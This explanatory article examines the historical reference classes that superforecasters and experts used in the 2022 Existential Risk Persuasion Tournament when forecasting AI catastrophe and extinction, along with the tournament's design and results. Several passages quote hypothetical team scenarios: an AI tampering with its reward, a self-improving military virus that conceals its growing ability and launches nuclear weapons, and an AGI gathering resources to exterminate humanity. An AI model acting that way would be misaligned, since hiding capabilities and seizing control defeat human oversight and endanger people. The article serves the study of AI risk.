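# Reference classes in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: the historical comparisons behind its forecasts of AI catastrophe and extinction

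## What was the tournament, and what did it ask about AI?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting competition that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants estimated the probability that artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers would cause a catastrophe or human extinction by 2100. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts in earlier tournaments, and the other 80 were experts on these dangers. The two groups argued in writing for about four months and could earn money for good arguments. They disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues,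 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, reports that neither group changed the other's views much.

No AI has ever caused a disaster on that scale, so many participants compared AI with earlier technologies, dangers and predictions about computers. Different comparisons can produce very different probabilities, so the choice of comparison may help explain the disagreement.

### Reference classes and base rates

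A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster takes a future event to resemble. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred within that set. Ezra Karger, an economist and FRI's research director, gave an example in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that a given person in the United States will die of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. Karger then said that the chance of dying from lightning is about one in 300,000. Rodriguez reasoned that allergic reactions to stings probably kill more people than lightning does, and raised the estimate to one in 70,000. The recorded figure is around one in 50,000.

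Taking the outside view means forecasting from the record of similar cases, here the statistics on how Americans die. Thinking about allergies and how dangerous a sting is belongs to the inside view, which means forecasting from how the particular case works. Rodriguez used both in the second answer, usefully starting with a number from the record and then adjusting it.

Forecasting researchers have recommended that order for decades. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that people who plan a project tend to take the inside view without noticing. They picture the steps of the plan and not the many ways similar plans have failed, so their forecasts are too hopeful. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the superforecasters and who helped design the XPT, gives forecasters similar advice: find the base rate, then adjust for what is unusual about the case. The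 adjustment may still be wrong, but the forecast starts from past events. Karger said that FRI did not yet know whether offering people reference classes improves their forecasts of very rare events on average.

The first step of Tetlock's advice is hard to apply to AI extinction. Karger pointed out that last year's deaths from lightning are a good guide to this year's, but there is no such record of extinctions caused by AI, so a forecaster has to choose a reference class by analogy. Two people can both follow Tetlock's advice faithfully and start from numbers that are orders of magnitude apart. The XPT's two groups agreed where the record is better. Both put the chance of extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as asteroid impacts, at about 0.004%, so the experts did not give high numbers to every risk.

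### Stages and incentives

The tournament had 59 questions. Everyone answered the ones about catastrophe and extinction, and each participant also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, with the option of answering more. (In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a follow-up on accuracy, the count is 172, probably because most questions asked about several dates.)

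*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy 2023) describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first submitted forecasts individually, without seeing anyone else's. FRI then put superforecasters on teams with other superforecasters and experts on teams with other experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts after discussion. The expert teams mixed fields, so an AI specialist might discuss AI with a nuclear weapons specialist. In the third stage, FRI merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the two groups debated before revising again. Finally, members of each merged team read the other teams' forecasts and discussions and could update one last time. Participants gave reasons for their forecasts throughout, writing more than five million words, and most spent dozens of hours on the tournament. They stopped updating on 31 October 2022,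 a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

For questions about 2024 and 2030, which would resolve soon enough to reward accuracy directly, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) set money aside for bonuses under a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they really believe. A small prize due in 2100 would motivate few people to work harder. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), a design paper for tournaments of this kind, therefore proposed pairing every distant question with one about what the other forecasters would predict, which organisers can score at once. It also proposed paying for explanations, on the ground that bare probabilities "win few hearts and minds". FRI adopted both ideas and, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, offered bonuses to participants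 who wrote persuasive rationales and also predicted other people's forecasts accurately.

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. Suppose a participant puts the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 1%. She then predicts that the superforecasters' median will be 0.5% and the experts' median 5%. The actual medians were 0.38% and 3%, so she missed by 0.12 and 2 percentage points. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version of the method in which the prize is inversely proportional to the square of the miss. Under that rule, a rival who guessed 4% for the experts would have missed by one point and earned four times as much on that prediction.

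Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other's answers can still give them a reason to think about the truth. Karger and colleagues give an example with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three answers match. All three answering zero is a stable outcome, since anyone who deviates alone loses the prize. All three answering 100 million is stable for the same reason. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer, the only stable outcome is for all three to do the work.

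That last assumption is a strong one for AI risk, where careful people did not reach the same answer. The XPT reduced the problem by asking participants to predict each group's forecasts separately, but a participant could then score well by knowing what superforecasters and experts tend to think, regardless of who was right. Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris a trial that supports the method. It split 1,500 members of the public evenly among three conditions: no reward for accuracy, a reward for accuracy against the true outcome, and a reward for matching what superforecasters would say. The two rewarded groups did about equally well, and both beat the unrewarded group. All the questions were short-range ones with known answers, so the trial does not show whether the method works for forecasts about 2100.

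Another weakness, which Karger and colleagues concede, is that a forecaster with information nobody else has, such as an article in a language few people read, earns more by ignoring it. They answer that large teams make private information rare. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. But an unusual historical comparison is harder to rediscover than an article. A participant who thought of an apt reference class that no one else would think of had no reason to use it when predicting the others' forecasts.

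The tournament's best-known results are the participants' own beliefs, which FRI collected alongside these predictions but did not reward for accuracy. Participants who predicted others' answers well did tend to give lower forecasts of risk.

### The participants

The superforecasters had earned that label in the Good Judgment Project, a research programme that Tetlock helped lead and that competed in tournaments for the US intelligence community. The project gave the label to the top 2% of its forecasters, according to *two directions for research on forecasting and decision*. They had answered questions such as who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be, usually no more than a year or two ahead. Nobody has been able to check a superforecaster's accuracy on forecasts eighty years ahead.

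FRI looked for experts by writing to organisations that work on existential risk, university departments, and university and company laboratories, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. It asked for at least three hours a week over three or four months and offered between $2,000 and $10,000. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 80 experts FRI chose, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate change, and 15 were generalists who study long-run risks to humanity.

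The groups also differed in their involvement with existential risk and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing good that help most. Among the experts, 44% said they had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many effective altruists had treated AI as a leading threat to humanity for years before 2022, so a good number of the experts probably already had a settled view of AI risk when they joined the tournament. FRI gives these percentages for all 80 experts, and the shares among the 32 AI specialists could be higher or lower.

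Karger called the experts "a convenience sample", meaning that they were people willing to spend four months on the exercise, not a random draw from any profession. More experts than superforecasters dropped out. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reverses the group sizes, giving 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. That must be a slip, since the same post reports medians from 88 superforecasters.

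### The AI questions and the answers

FRI spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. Two questions matter most here:

- **AI catastrophe:** AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period.
- **AI extinction:** AI causes human extinction or reduces the world population below 5,000.

Participants gave probabilities that AI would cause a catastrophe, and that it would cause human extinction, by the end of 2030, 2050 and 2100. In a population of eight billion, a catastrophe means at least 800 million deaths, roughly ten times the toll of the Second World War. An AI disaster that killed 5% of humanity would not count, and neither would one that killed 15% evenly over half a century. Deaths that AI caused indirectly would count, and several teams discussed AI-designed pathogens and AI-triggered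 nuclear war as ways to meet the definition.

These are the median final forecasts, as Hadshar reports them. "Experts" here means the AI experts only.

| Question | Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | Experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
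| AI extinction | Experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and their median for catastrophe is between five and six times as high. For 2030 the ratios are much larger, 200 for extinction and 35 for catastrophe, although both groups thought either outcome very unlikely by then.

The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by AI by 2100 is a little under a fifth of their median for catastrophe, and the experts' is a quarter. These ratios are rough, because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other. Still, most of the eightfold gap between the groups on extinction is already present in their forecasts of catastrophe. The groups seem to have disagreed mainly about whether AI would kill hundreds of millions of people, and less about whether such a disaster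 would lead to extinction.

The smallest numbers deserve little trust. A median of 0.0001% is one in a million, and Karger admitted that researchers do not know how to get reliable forecasts of such rare events. In a separate survey of the public, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found that asking about extinction in odds instead of percentages lowered the answers by a factor of about a million. When readers raised this result in the comments on FRI's announcement, an FRI employee replied that superforecasters and experts were probably less susceptible to the effect, but did not cite any test of them.

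Other questions were about AI progress, and on some of these the two groups were closer. Both expected powerful AI within the lifetime of many people now alive. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, which FRI defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. For the year in which an AI would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers, the experts gave 2038 and the superforecasters 2050. But the groups disagreed sharply about what AI would do to the world. AI experts, for example, saw a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters saw a 2% to 3% chance.

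### What the team rationales can and cannot show

Most of what we know about the participants' comparisons comes from the team rationales. FRI asked each team to summarize the main arguments its members had made for lower and higher forecasts. Hadshar quotes at length from nine of these summaries, numbered 336 to 344, and groups the arguments by theme and by whether they support a lower or higher forecast.

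The rationales rarely record whether a superforecaster or an expert made a given argument, which makes it hard to use them to explain the difference between the two groups. The teams were mixed by the time they argued across groups. Team 337 contrasts "optimists" with "pessimists", which sorts people by forecast rather than background. Team 341 credits one argument, about an AI tampering with its own reward, to "the team's AI expert", but that is an exception. A participant who commented on the announcement remembered teammates as a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames. Arguments for low numbers did not necessarily come from superforecasters, or arguments for high numbers from experts, because some experts gave low forecasts and people in a debate often supply arguments for views they do not hold.

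The rationales also don't show how much weight each argument carried. A comparison that one person mentioned once can take up as much room as one that decided the forecasts of half the team, and the summaries seldom include the probability a comparison led to. Sometimes the reference class itself is missing. Team 341 judged mass killing on this scale very unlikely "based on even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate", but in the passage Hadshar quotes, the team does not name the cases it was counting.

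The arguments are mostly sorted correctly into those for higher and lower forecasts, with at least one error. Team 343 listed the idea that an AI might cool the planet to suit its servers and leave it unfit for humans under arguments for lower forecasts, and Hadshar moved it to arguments for higher ones. Teammates also summarised the arguments, and FRI staff then chose what to quote. Karger warned Rodriguez and Harris that FRI's own account of the debates was "filtered through the researchers and the research assistants". The rationales are good evidence that people raised a comparison and of whether they thought it supported higher or lower forecasts, but attributing it to the superforecasters or the experts requires other evidence.

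## Which past events supported low estimates?

Participants could give a low forecast of AI catastrophe or extinction because they doubted that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, expected it to arrive but change the world less than its enthusiasts claimed, or expected most people to survive it. The arguments for lower forecasts draw on six comparisons with the past, which support different doubts.

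A few of the six are strict reference classes, with past cases that a forecaster could count. Others are looser analogies, such as one team's comparison of remote tribes with raccoons, and a forecaster couldn't get a probability from them by counting cases.

| Comparison | What it bears on | Cases a forecaster could count |
|---|---|---|
| Failed forecasts of AI | Whether and when powerful AI arrives | Dated predictions whose dates have passed |
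| Attacks on computer systems | When powerful AI arrives | Computing technologies that attackers held back, though the team named none |
| Technologies such as the internet | How much powerful AI changes the world | Past technologies and the predictions people made about them |
| Rarity of mass death | Whether AI kills a tenth of humanity or more | Disasters on that scale |
| Remote peoples and raccoons | Whether a catastrophe ends in extinction | None; this is an analogy |
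| Regulation and defence | Mainly whether AI kills, partly when it arrives | Past dangers and how well people controlled them, though the teams listed few |

### Failed forecasts of AI

Five of the nine teams whose summaries Hadshar quotes argued that people have often predicted powerful AI too early. Much of this discussion was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Team 336 recalled "previous bold claims on impending AGI (Kurzweil for example) that didn't pan out". Ray Kurzweil is an inventor and futurist who has for decades published predictions about what computers will do by particular dates. Team 340 thought AI experts and enthusiasts had a record of "extreme optimism" and that forecasters should discount what they say.

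*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar's companion post on when participants expected AI to arrive, gives more of the evidence. Team 337 cited two Wikipedia pages, one on past predictions about AI and one on the forecasts for 2019 in Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The team concluded that predictions about AI had mostly been too optimistic, though it stressed that predictions about technology are sometimes too pessimistic. Team 341 noted that the idea of AI was about 75 years old and that many optimistic predictions in that time had "failed to account for potential challenges".

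All this was a reason to distrust people who say AGI is near. Two members of team 342 made this argument about Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who argues that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. They wanted the team to give his views little weight, partly because of what they called "a track record of incorrect predictions".

Team 343 suggested that such forecasts go wrong because progress can slow unexpectedly. Earlier machine learning methods greatly expanded what computers could do and then hit limits that anyone extending the early trend would have missed. This kind of growth follows an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and later flattens, and nobody can tell from the early part where it will bend. The team also mentioned driverless cars, where the first 90% of the problem took about 10% of the work. Even when an AI system can do nearly everything a task requires, most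 of the work may remain.

Failed forecasts come close to being a true reference class. Someone could collect predictions of human-level AI whose dates have passed and count the failures, but none of the quoted teams reported doing so. Every prediction of a first event fails until the event happens, so the record would look the same a year before AGI as a century before it. A long run of failures is therefore a good reason to distrust confident forecasts that AGI will arrive soon, but a much weaker reason to think it is far away.

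The teams disagreed about which forecasters had been discredited. Team 336 used Kurzweil as its example of failure, but Hadshar also quotes team 341 naming him as an expert forecasters might reasonably defer to, along with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had written a long report on when transformative AI might become affordable. Team 343, which had warned about S-shaped curves, also recorded the argument that machine learning researchers had recently reached milestones "faster than expected". If forecasters had gone from overestimating progress to underestimating it, the older failures would be a poor guide to the accuracy of newer forecasts.

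Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, recalled that many superforecasters suspected recent progress was "the same kind of hype that led to prior disappointments with AI". *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 Astral Codex Ten blog post on the results, quotes his account. His recollection is some evidence that superforecasters in particular made this comparison, although he dealt with only a small fraction of the 169 participants.

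McCluskey could see why the sceptics thought so. People who followed AI through headlines would have seen 75 years of hype, with the big breakthrough always about 30 years away. He conceded that industries rarely switch quickly from decades of overstating their progress to understating it. He believed that AI had done so, but in 2022 he was relying mostly on his own judgment and had little evidence he could put into words. He wanted to measure how much of human cognition the most general AI system could replace. His impression was that the share had risen from under 1% to about 10% in a decade, but he never found a way to support this with solid evidence.

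It is less clear how much the comparison lowered anyone's forecast of extinction. In a passage McCluskey quotes in the Astral Codex Ten post, FRI concluded that superforecasters' doubts did not come mainly from expecting another "AI winter", a period in which progress stalls. The two groups also gave similar forecasts of how well AI would do on three standard tests by 2030. McCluskey inferred that they disagreed about whether a system that did well would do so because it was becoming generally intelligent or because its developers had tuned it for narrow tasks.

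Answers about AGI itself fit this reading. One question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of a well-known book on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar reports a median of 75% by 2100 among the superforecasters who answered, and 87% among only five AI experts. The members of team 337 who cited over-optimistic predictions still put the chance at around 70%. The postmortem survey asked about AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour fully or cause an equally profound change, and its medians for 2070 were much lower, at 13% and 20%. The answers depended heavily on the definition, but under either one the groups were much closer than on extinction.

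People still use the comparison. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* adds a prediction by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who said in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within six months. When it did not, Amodei said the prediction had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When pressed, he said this was true on many teams but not everywhere.

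### Attacks on computer systems

Team 341 also expected delay, arguing from evolutionary theory and the history of attacks on computers that AGI's development would be "slowed and perhaps at times reversed due to its many vulnerabilities". In the passage Hadshar quotes, the likely attackers included governments, protesters, criminals and cryptocurrency miners who wanted the computing power. AGI systems might also attack one another.

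The team listed several weak points an AGI might have. Attackers could poison the large amounts of data that AI systems learn from, as researchers had already demonstrated with image and speech recognition systems. Attackers could also bomb or sabotage the building that housed the AGI. If the AGI ran across many sites instead, it might be slow to detect an attack and repair the damage.

Attacks on computers are common enough to count, but the team named no example of attacks holding a technology back for years, which is the outcome that matters here. Computers have spread into almost everything despite decades of attacks. As a reference class, computing therefore supports a forecast that AI developers will suffer many attacks, but it supports much weaker conclusions about how far those attacks will set them back.

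Team 341 also used the same history in an argument for higher forecasts. Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. The team imagined a military project called Stuxnet II, whose virus learns to improve itself without revealing how much it has improved. In a test, its makers instruct it to take over industrial control systems and launch nuclear weapons at a hostile country. It passes, and then decides to prove itself in a real attack. A hostile AI could exploit the same insecure computers that cause problems for people building AI.

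Delay alone can still lower a forecast that has a deadline. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute held a structured debate between people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it. It asked both groups about the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including major population declines and extinction. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Those sceptics' low forecasts for 2100 therefore partly reflected their views about timing. But attacks on AI developers would have to delay them by decades to move much of the danger past 2100.

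### Technologies that changed the economy less than predicted

Some participants accepted that AI would keep improving but doubted that it would matter as much as others thought. In an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, McCluskey recalled sceptics pointing to technologies, such as the internet, that had done less for economic growth than people predicted. He wrote that such memories create a presumption that whoever predicts the biggest effects from a new technology is usually wrong. None of the team arguments that Hadshar quotes mentions the internet's effect on growth, so the evidence for this comparison is one participant's recollection.

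The presumption has some merit, because when many people predict what a technology will do, the highest predictions will tend to come from those who erred upward. A forecaster could test it by comparing what people said about past technologies at the time with what happened. The comparison would have to include technologies that people underestimated as well as the disappointments that sceptics remember.

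Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that nobody has yet established how much the internet has added to growth in three decades. Thousands of economists are still trying to work out why countries grew in the past, even though they already have the data. Calling the internet a disappointment therefore relies on a disputed reading of its effects. Karger mentioned that people also compare AI to the Industrial Revolution, which would suggest a very different outcome.

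AI experts and superforecasters may have disagreed little about the chance of explosive economic growth. Hadshar reports that in the postmortem survey, the median answer was 5% among 23 AI experts and 3% among superforecasters. The same question in the tournament produced a much larger gap, 25% against 2% to 3%, but only five AI experts answered it. The survey offered no reward for accuracy, and people may have spent less time on it. Still, its larger sample of AI experts suggests that the internet comparison did little to separate the groups.

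A technology can also be dangerous without adding much to economic growth. Nuclear weapons, for example, have done little for growth and could kill hundreds of millions of people. The internet comparison should therefore lower a forecast of AI catastrophe only for someone who thinks AI must spread through the economy before it can do that much harm. Many participants probably thought something like this. Karger described one possible view to Rodriguez and Harris in which the world adopts improving AI gradually and under regulation. On that view, output doesn't jump suddenly, and people have time to notice when something is going wrong. Karger thought the growth question got at "a key mechanism" behind the differences over risk.

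### The rarity of events that kill a tenth of humanity

Team 341, which Hadshar quotes, appealed to "the base rate" without giving a number and combined two separate arguments, that killing so many people is hard to organise and that disasters on this scale are rare. The first is an inside-view argument about how an AI would do it, so only the rarity of past disasters gives a base rate.

The natural reference class is disasters of any cause that met the tournament's threshold of killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years, but there may not have been any. Astral Codex Ten discusses the two best-known candidates, the Black Death and the Mongol conquests. Each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over several decades.

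The five-year limit matters a lot because a disaster that kills 20% of humanity evenly over 25 years kills only 4% in any five. It would qualify only if half the deaths fell within a single five-year period. The Mongol conquests are very unlikely to qualify, since they went on for much of the thirteenth century. The Black Death is more likely to, because its first wave crossed most of Europe between 1347 and 1351. Whether it does depends on how many people died elsewhere in the same years, and estimates of that are rough.

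So a forecaster has to decide whether the record contains zero, one or two cases, and how many centuries to include. Different choices give different base rates, all of them low. For human extinction, the count has to be zero, because otherwise no one would be here to count. The lack of past cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

People also disagreed about whether the historical record applies to AI. In the comments on Hadshar's post, one reader argued that the outside view is worth less for AI because AI lacks the fairly clear reference classes that political events have. Another replied that an AI could cause extinction only by winning some kind of war or struggle against humanity, which makes the question partly geopolitical. The history of wars and massacres is a sensible place to begin if AI is one more possible cause of war and mass death, but it includes no fight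 as hard as one against an AI more capable than any human army.

Experts and superforecasters could start from past cases when forecasting natural plagues, but they had no agreed starting number for AI. Astral Codex Ten estimated that centuries of records imply about a 20% chance of the kind of plague the tournament asked about by 2100. Experts forecast 8% and superforecasters 4%. Both forecasts were below the historical rate, which makes sense given modern medicine, and they were within a factor of two of each other.

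Results on the tournament's shorter-range questions support low estimates based on rarity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that simple algorithms performed well on these questions, partly because many were about unlikely events that did not occur. Expecting rare events not to happen is usually a good policy, but it is equally compatible with a 0.38% and a 3% forecast of extinction by AI by 2100, since both mean that it will almost certainly not happen.

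### Remote peoples and raccoons

On the extinction question, several teams argued that even a terrible AI disaster would leave survivors. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining, so more than 99.9999% of the eight billion people alive would have to die.

Team 344 pointed out, in a passage Hadshar quotes, that two million people live in the Sahara, "one of the most hostile locations on the planet". That is 400 times the extinction threshold. The team put the number of people in uncontacted tribes at about ten thousand, which is also above the threshold. Team 342 argued that humanity could survive the worst possible bioweapon if a single tribe isolated itself completely. Team 337 added that people are ingenious and have adapted to enormous changes before.

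Even if an AI could reach these people, it might have no reason to try. Team 343 wrote that it "would not expect an AGI to exterminate all the world's racoon population", because raccoons pose little or no threat to it. The team thought people in remote parts of Papua New Guinea would be no more of a threat, so an AGI at war with humanity would fight only the humans who could fight back. Team 339 considered the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that has been told to make as many paperclips as possible and turns everything it can into them. The team argued that even this AI would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village for human bodies to use as material.

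The figures for the Sahara and the tribes count possible survivors of a future catastrophe rather than actual survivors of past ones. They show that extinction would be hard to cause, but not how likely it is. The tribes are also a slightly odd example of resilience. As team 344 noted, many of them live under special protection from the outside world, so their survival depends partly on governments' restraint. A forecaster who relies on this example is assuming that an AI would show similar restraint, or at least similar indifference.

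An AI could look for survivors on remote islands, which a pathogen cannot do, and Astral Codex Ten suggests that this may be why participants gave AI the highest extinction risk of any danger. An AI that was indifferent to people might also kill them without looking for them. Team 338 gave the example of an AI that lowers the amount of oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, which would kill people even in the Sahara. Raccoons are also a convenient example because they do well around people, who have unintentionally wiped out less adaptable species.

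The disagreement is about an AI's goals and how much of the planet it would alter to achieve them. Isolated people would have a good chance of surviving an AI that aimed only to defeat its rivals, but isolation would give them little protection from one that aimed to remake the Earth.

The argument that people in remote places would survive gives almost no reason to lower a forecast of AI catastrophe. Every person in the Sahara and every uncontacted tribe could survive an event that killed 800 million people elsewhere. The argument also cannot explain most of the gap between the groups of forecasters, because that gap was already present in their forecasts of catastrophe. A commenter on Hadshar's post pointed out that people could survive but permanently lose control of their future, and wondered what participants would have said about that outcome, which the tournament did not ask about.

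### Regulation and defence

The last comparison is with dangers that people have managed to contain. According to a summary that Hadshar quotes, the optimists in team 337 thought that "regulation and control would develop if/when AI become a risk". A member of team 341 imagined that the countries where most AGI researchers want to live could pass laws steering those researchers towards safer work. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the less worried participants were more confident that regulation or restrictions on data would slow AI's progress, and that people would not use systems they thought dangerous.

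These passages express confidence in regulation without naming a danger that regulation has already dealt with. A forecaster could build a reference class of dangerous technologies and judge how well governments controlled each one, but people would dispute those judgments. Nuclear weapons would be an obvious example. No country has used one in war since 1945, which suggests that control has worked, but Hadshar reports that the superforecasters still gave them a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, almost twice their figure for AI.

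The teams were more specific about defence. Team 336 reasoned that an AGI with the goal of killing everyone would first need chips, mines and robots, and that humans would try to stop it while it was acquiring them. The team listed the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan as possible opponents. Team 342 compared AI weapons with the countermeasures they would provoke. It suggested that swarms of small armed drones might be vulnerable to anti-drone weapons, and that the AI that designs a pathogen might also help design the vaccine.

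Team 339 turned this into a general warning about forecasting. It wrote that people tend to "under-forecast 'defense' in these highly uncertain scenarios without a base rate". The team applied this to AI safety research, which it expected to keep growing and perhaps produce breakthroughs because so many people had become interested in it. The warning is plausible, because a forecaster can describe a new threat in detail before anyone has started work on the response, which makes the threat easier to imagine. But the claim needs a record of forecasts to support it, and the team did not cite one.

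Defences may come too late if the danger appears quickly. Team 342 expected anti-drone weapons to lag several years behind drones, and said that producing vaccines at scale would take time. Such delays are tolerable when a threat grows slowly, but the tournament's definition of catastrophe allows only five years for the deaths, so a defence that arrives in the fourth year may be too late. Team 336 also recorded the worry that, with sufficiently powerful AI, people "may not get many chances" to correct a first mistake.

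The teams disagreed about whether people would keep AI away from nuclear weapons. Members of team 344 saw no reason to give an AI control of them, because nuclear war involves built-in delays that faster decisions would not remove. Team 338 recorded the opposite argument, that armed forces want to respond more quickly to a suspected nuclear attack and might hand more of the decision to AI in the mistaken belief that it was less likely to launch by accident. The pessimists in team 337 did not seem to think that regulating AI was possible.

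Team 344 had one piece of forecasting evidence against the idea that people underestimate defence. In a tournament on the platform Hypermind, forecasters predicted how AI would score on several benchmarks in 2022. They underestimated progress on most of them but overestimated it on the only one closely related to safety. The team called this "isolated, but illustrative". A single benchmark can hardly establish a general tendency, but team 339 offered no forecasting record for the opposing view.

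## Which past events and trends supported high estimates?

The arguments for higher forecasts drew mostly on the recent history of AI. Teams pointed to decades of growth in computing power and to AI systems that had improved faster than forecasters expected. A few passages briefly compared AI with something else, such as the supply failures of the Covid-19 pandemic. Much of the remaining argument was reasoning about what a powerful AI would do, with no past cases to count. Participants could also start from probabilities that other people had published.

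### Growth in computing power

Computers have become faster and cheaper for as long as they have existed, and several teams extrapolated that trend. In a passage Hadshar quotes, some members of team 337 looked back over 78 years of improvement in data processing, as many years as remained until 2100. They argued that even a fraction of that improvement would bring far more processing power within a couple of decades. Team 336 thought quantum computers might help exponential growth continue for another century.

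More computing power matters only if it produces more capable AI. Team 343 cited the scaling hypothesis, the view that AGI needs no further theoretical breakthroughs, only larger versions of existing systems. Team 338 recorded a guess that another 5 to 15 orders of magnitude of computing power, or the equivalent in better algorithms, would soon produce AI that contributed enough to AI research to start a feedback loop.

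If the computing power used to train the largest systems doubled every year, an increase of five orders of magnitude would take about 17 years and an increase of fifteen would take about 50. If it doubled every two years, the same increases would take about 33 and 100 years, and the upper end of that range would fall after 2100.

The result also depends on which period a forecaster extrapolates from. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* mentions a 2018 OpenAI post that found the cost of the most expensive training runs doubling every 3.6 months. Later analysis of more data suggested a doubling time of about six months. Over five years, the first rate multiplies the cost by about 100,000 and the second by about 1,000.

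Neither rate could last long, because part of the growth came from companies spending more. Team 341 cited a calculation that, if the earlier trend continued, a single experiment would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the entire budget of the biggest companies. Team 338 warned that people who project computing power directly are assuming, perhaps without noticing, that spending will keep rising at the recent rate.

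About 30 superforecasters also forecast the cost of the largest training run, and their medians imply that it would double every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050. Ajeya Cotra's report on transformative AI, which team 341 cited, had assumed a doubling every 2.5 years. Over that period, the cost would rise eight- or ninefold at the superforecasters' rate and more than a thousandfold at Cotra's. Many participants had estimated the current cost and applied a modest multiplier, which is closer to assuming no change than to extending a trend.

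Hadshar put the superforecasters' medians for spending, chip prices and algorithms into Cotra's model and changed nothing else. This lowered the chance that someone could afford enough computing power for transformative AI by 2050 from about 46% to about 20%. Forecasts from experts of all kinds were closer to Cotra's but gave results similar to the superforecasters'. The two groups therefore seem to have differed more from Cotra than from each other in how willing they were to extend the trend. The trend is also evidence only about when powerful AI will arrive, so a forecaster needs some other reason to think that powerful AI would kill people.

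### Forecasts that AI progress overtook

Several teams argued that people had recently underestimated AI. Team 343 wrote that researchers have a history of defining tasks that seem impossible and then achieving them within a decade or two. A member of team 344 listed four new systems, including AlphaCode, which writes programs, and Imagen, which makes pictures from descriptions. That member thought most machine learning researchers ten years earlier would have considered such abilities very unlikely by 2022. This is plausible, but it is a guess about what those researchers would have said.

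Team 344 also cited the Hypermind tournament, whose forecasts can be compared with actual progress. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) describes commissioning these forecasts in 2021 for four benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. Progress exceeded the forecasts most in mathematics.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for 2022 | Best result |
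|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in many academic and professional subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classifying images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best score on MATH in 2021 was 6.9%, and forecasters had not expected AI to pass 50% until 2025. Team 344 linked the altered-images benchmark to safety because a system that is easy to fool is hard to trust. Progress on that benchmark fell short of the forecast by about four percentage points, while the video result beat its forecast by about two, so both misses were small. The case that forecasters underestimated AI progress depends mainly on MATH and MMLU, which are not fully independent because large language models were responsible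 for both results.

Part of the surprise on MMLU may have come from Hypermind's entry form. A forecaster commenting on *AI forecasting one year in* pointed out that the form limited how wide a range people could enter, which could make them look more confident than they were. The commenter thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that their own range would have included the MMLU result without the limit, but was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above their 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also consulted forecasters who specialised in AI, and progress surprised them too.

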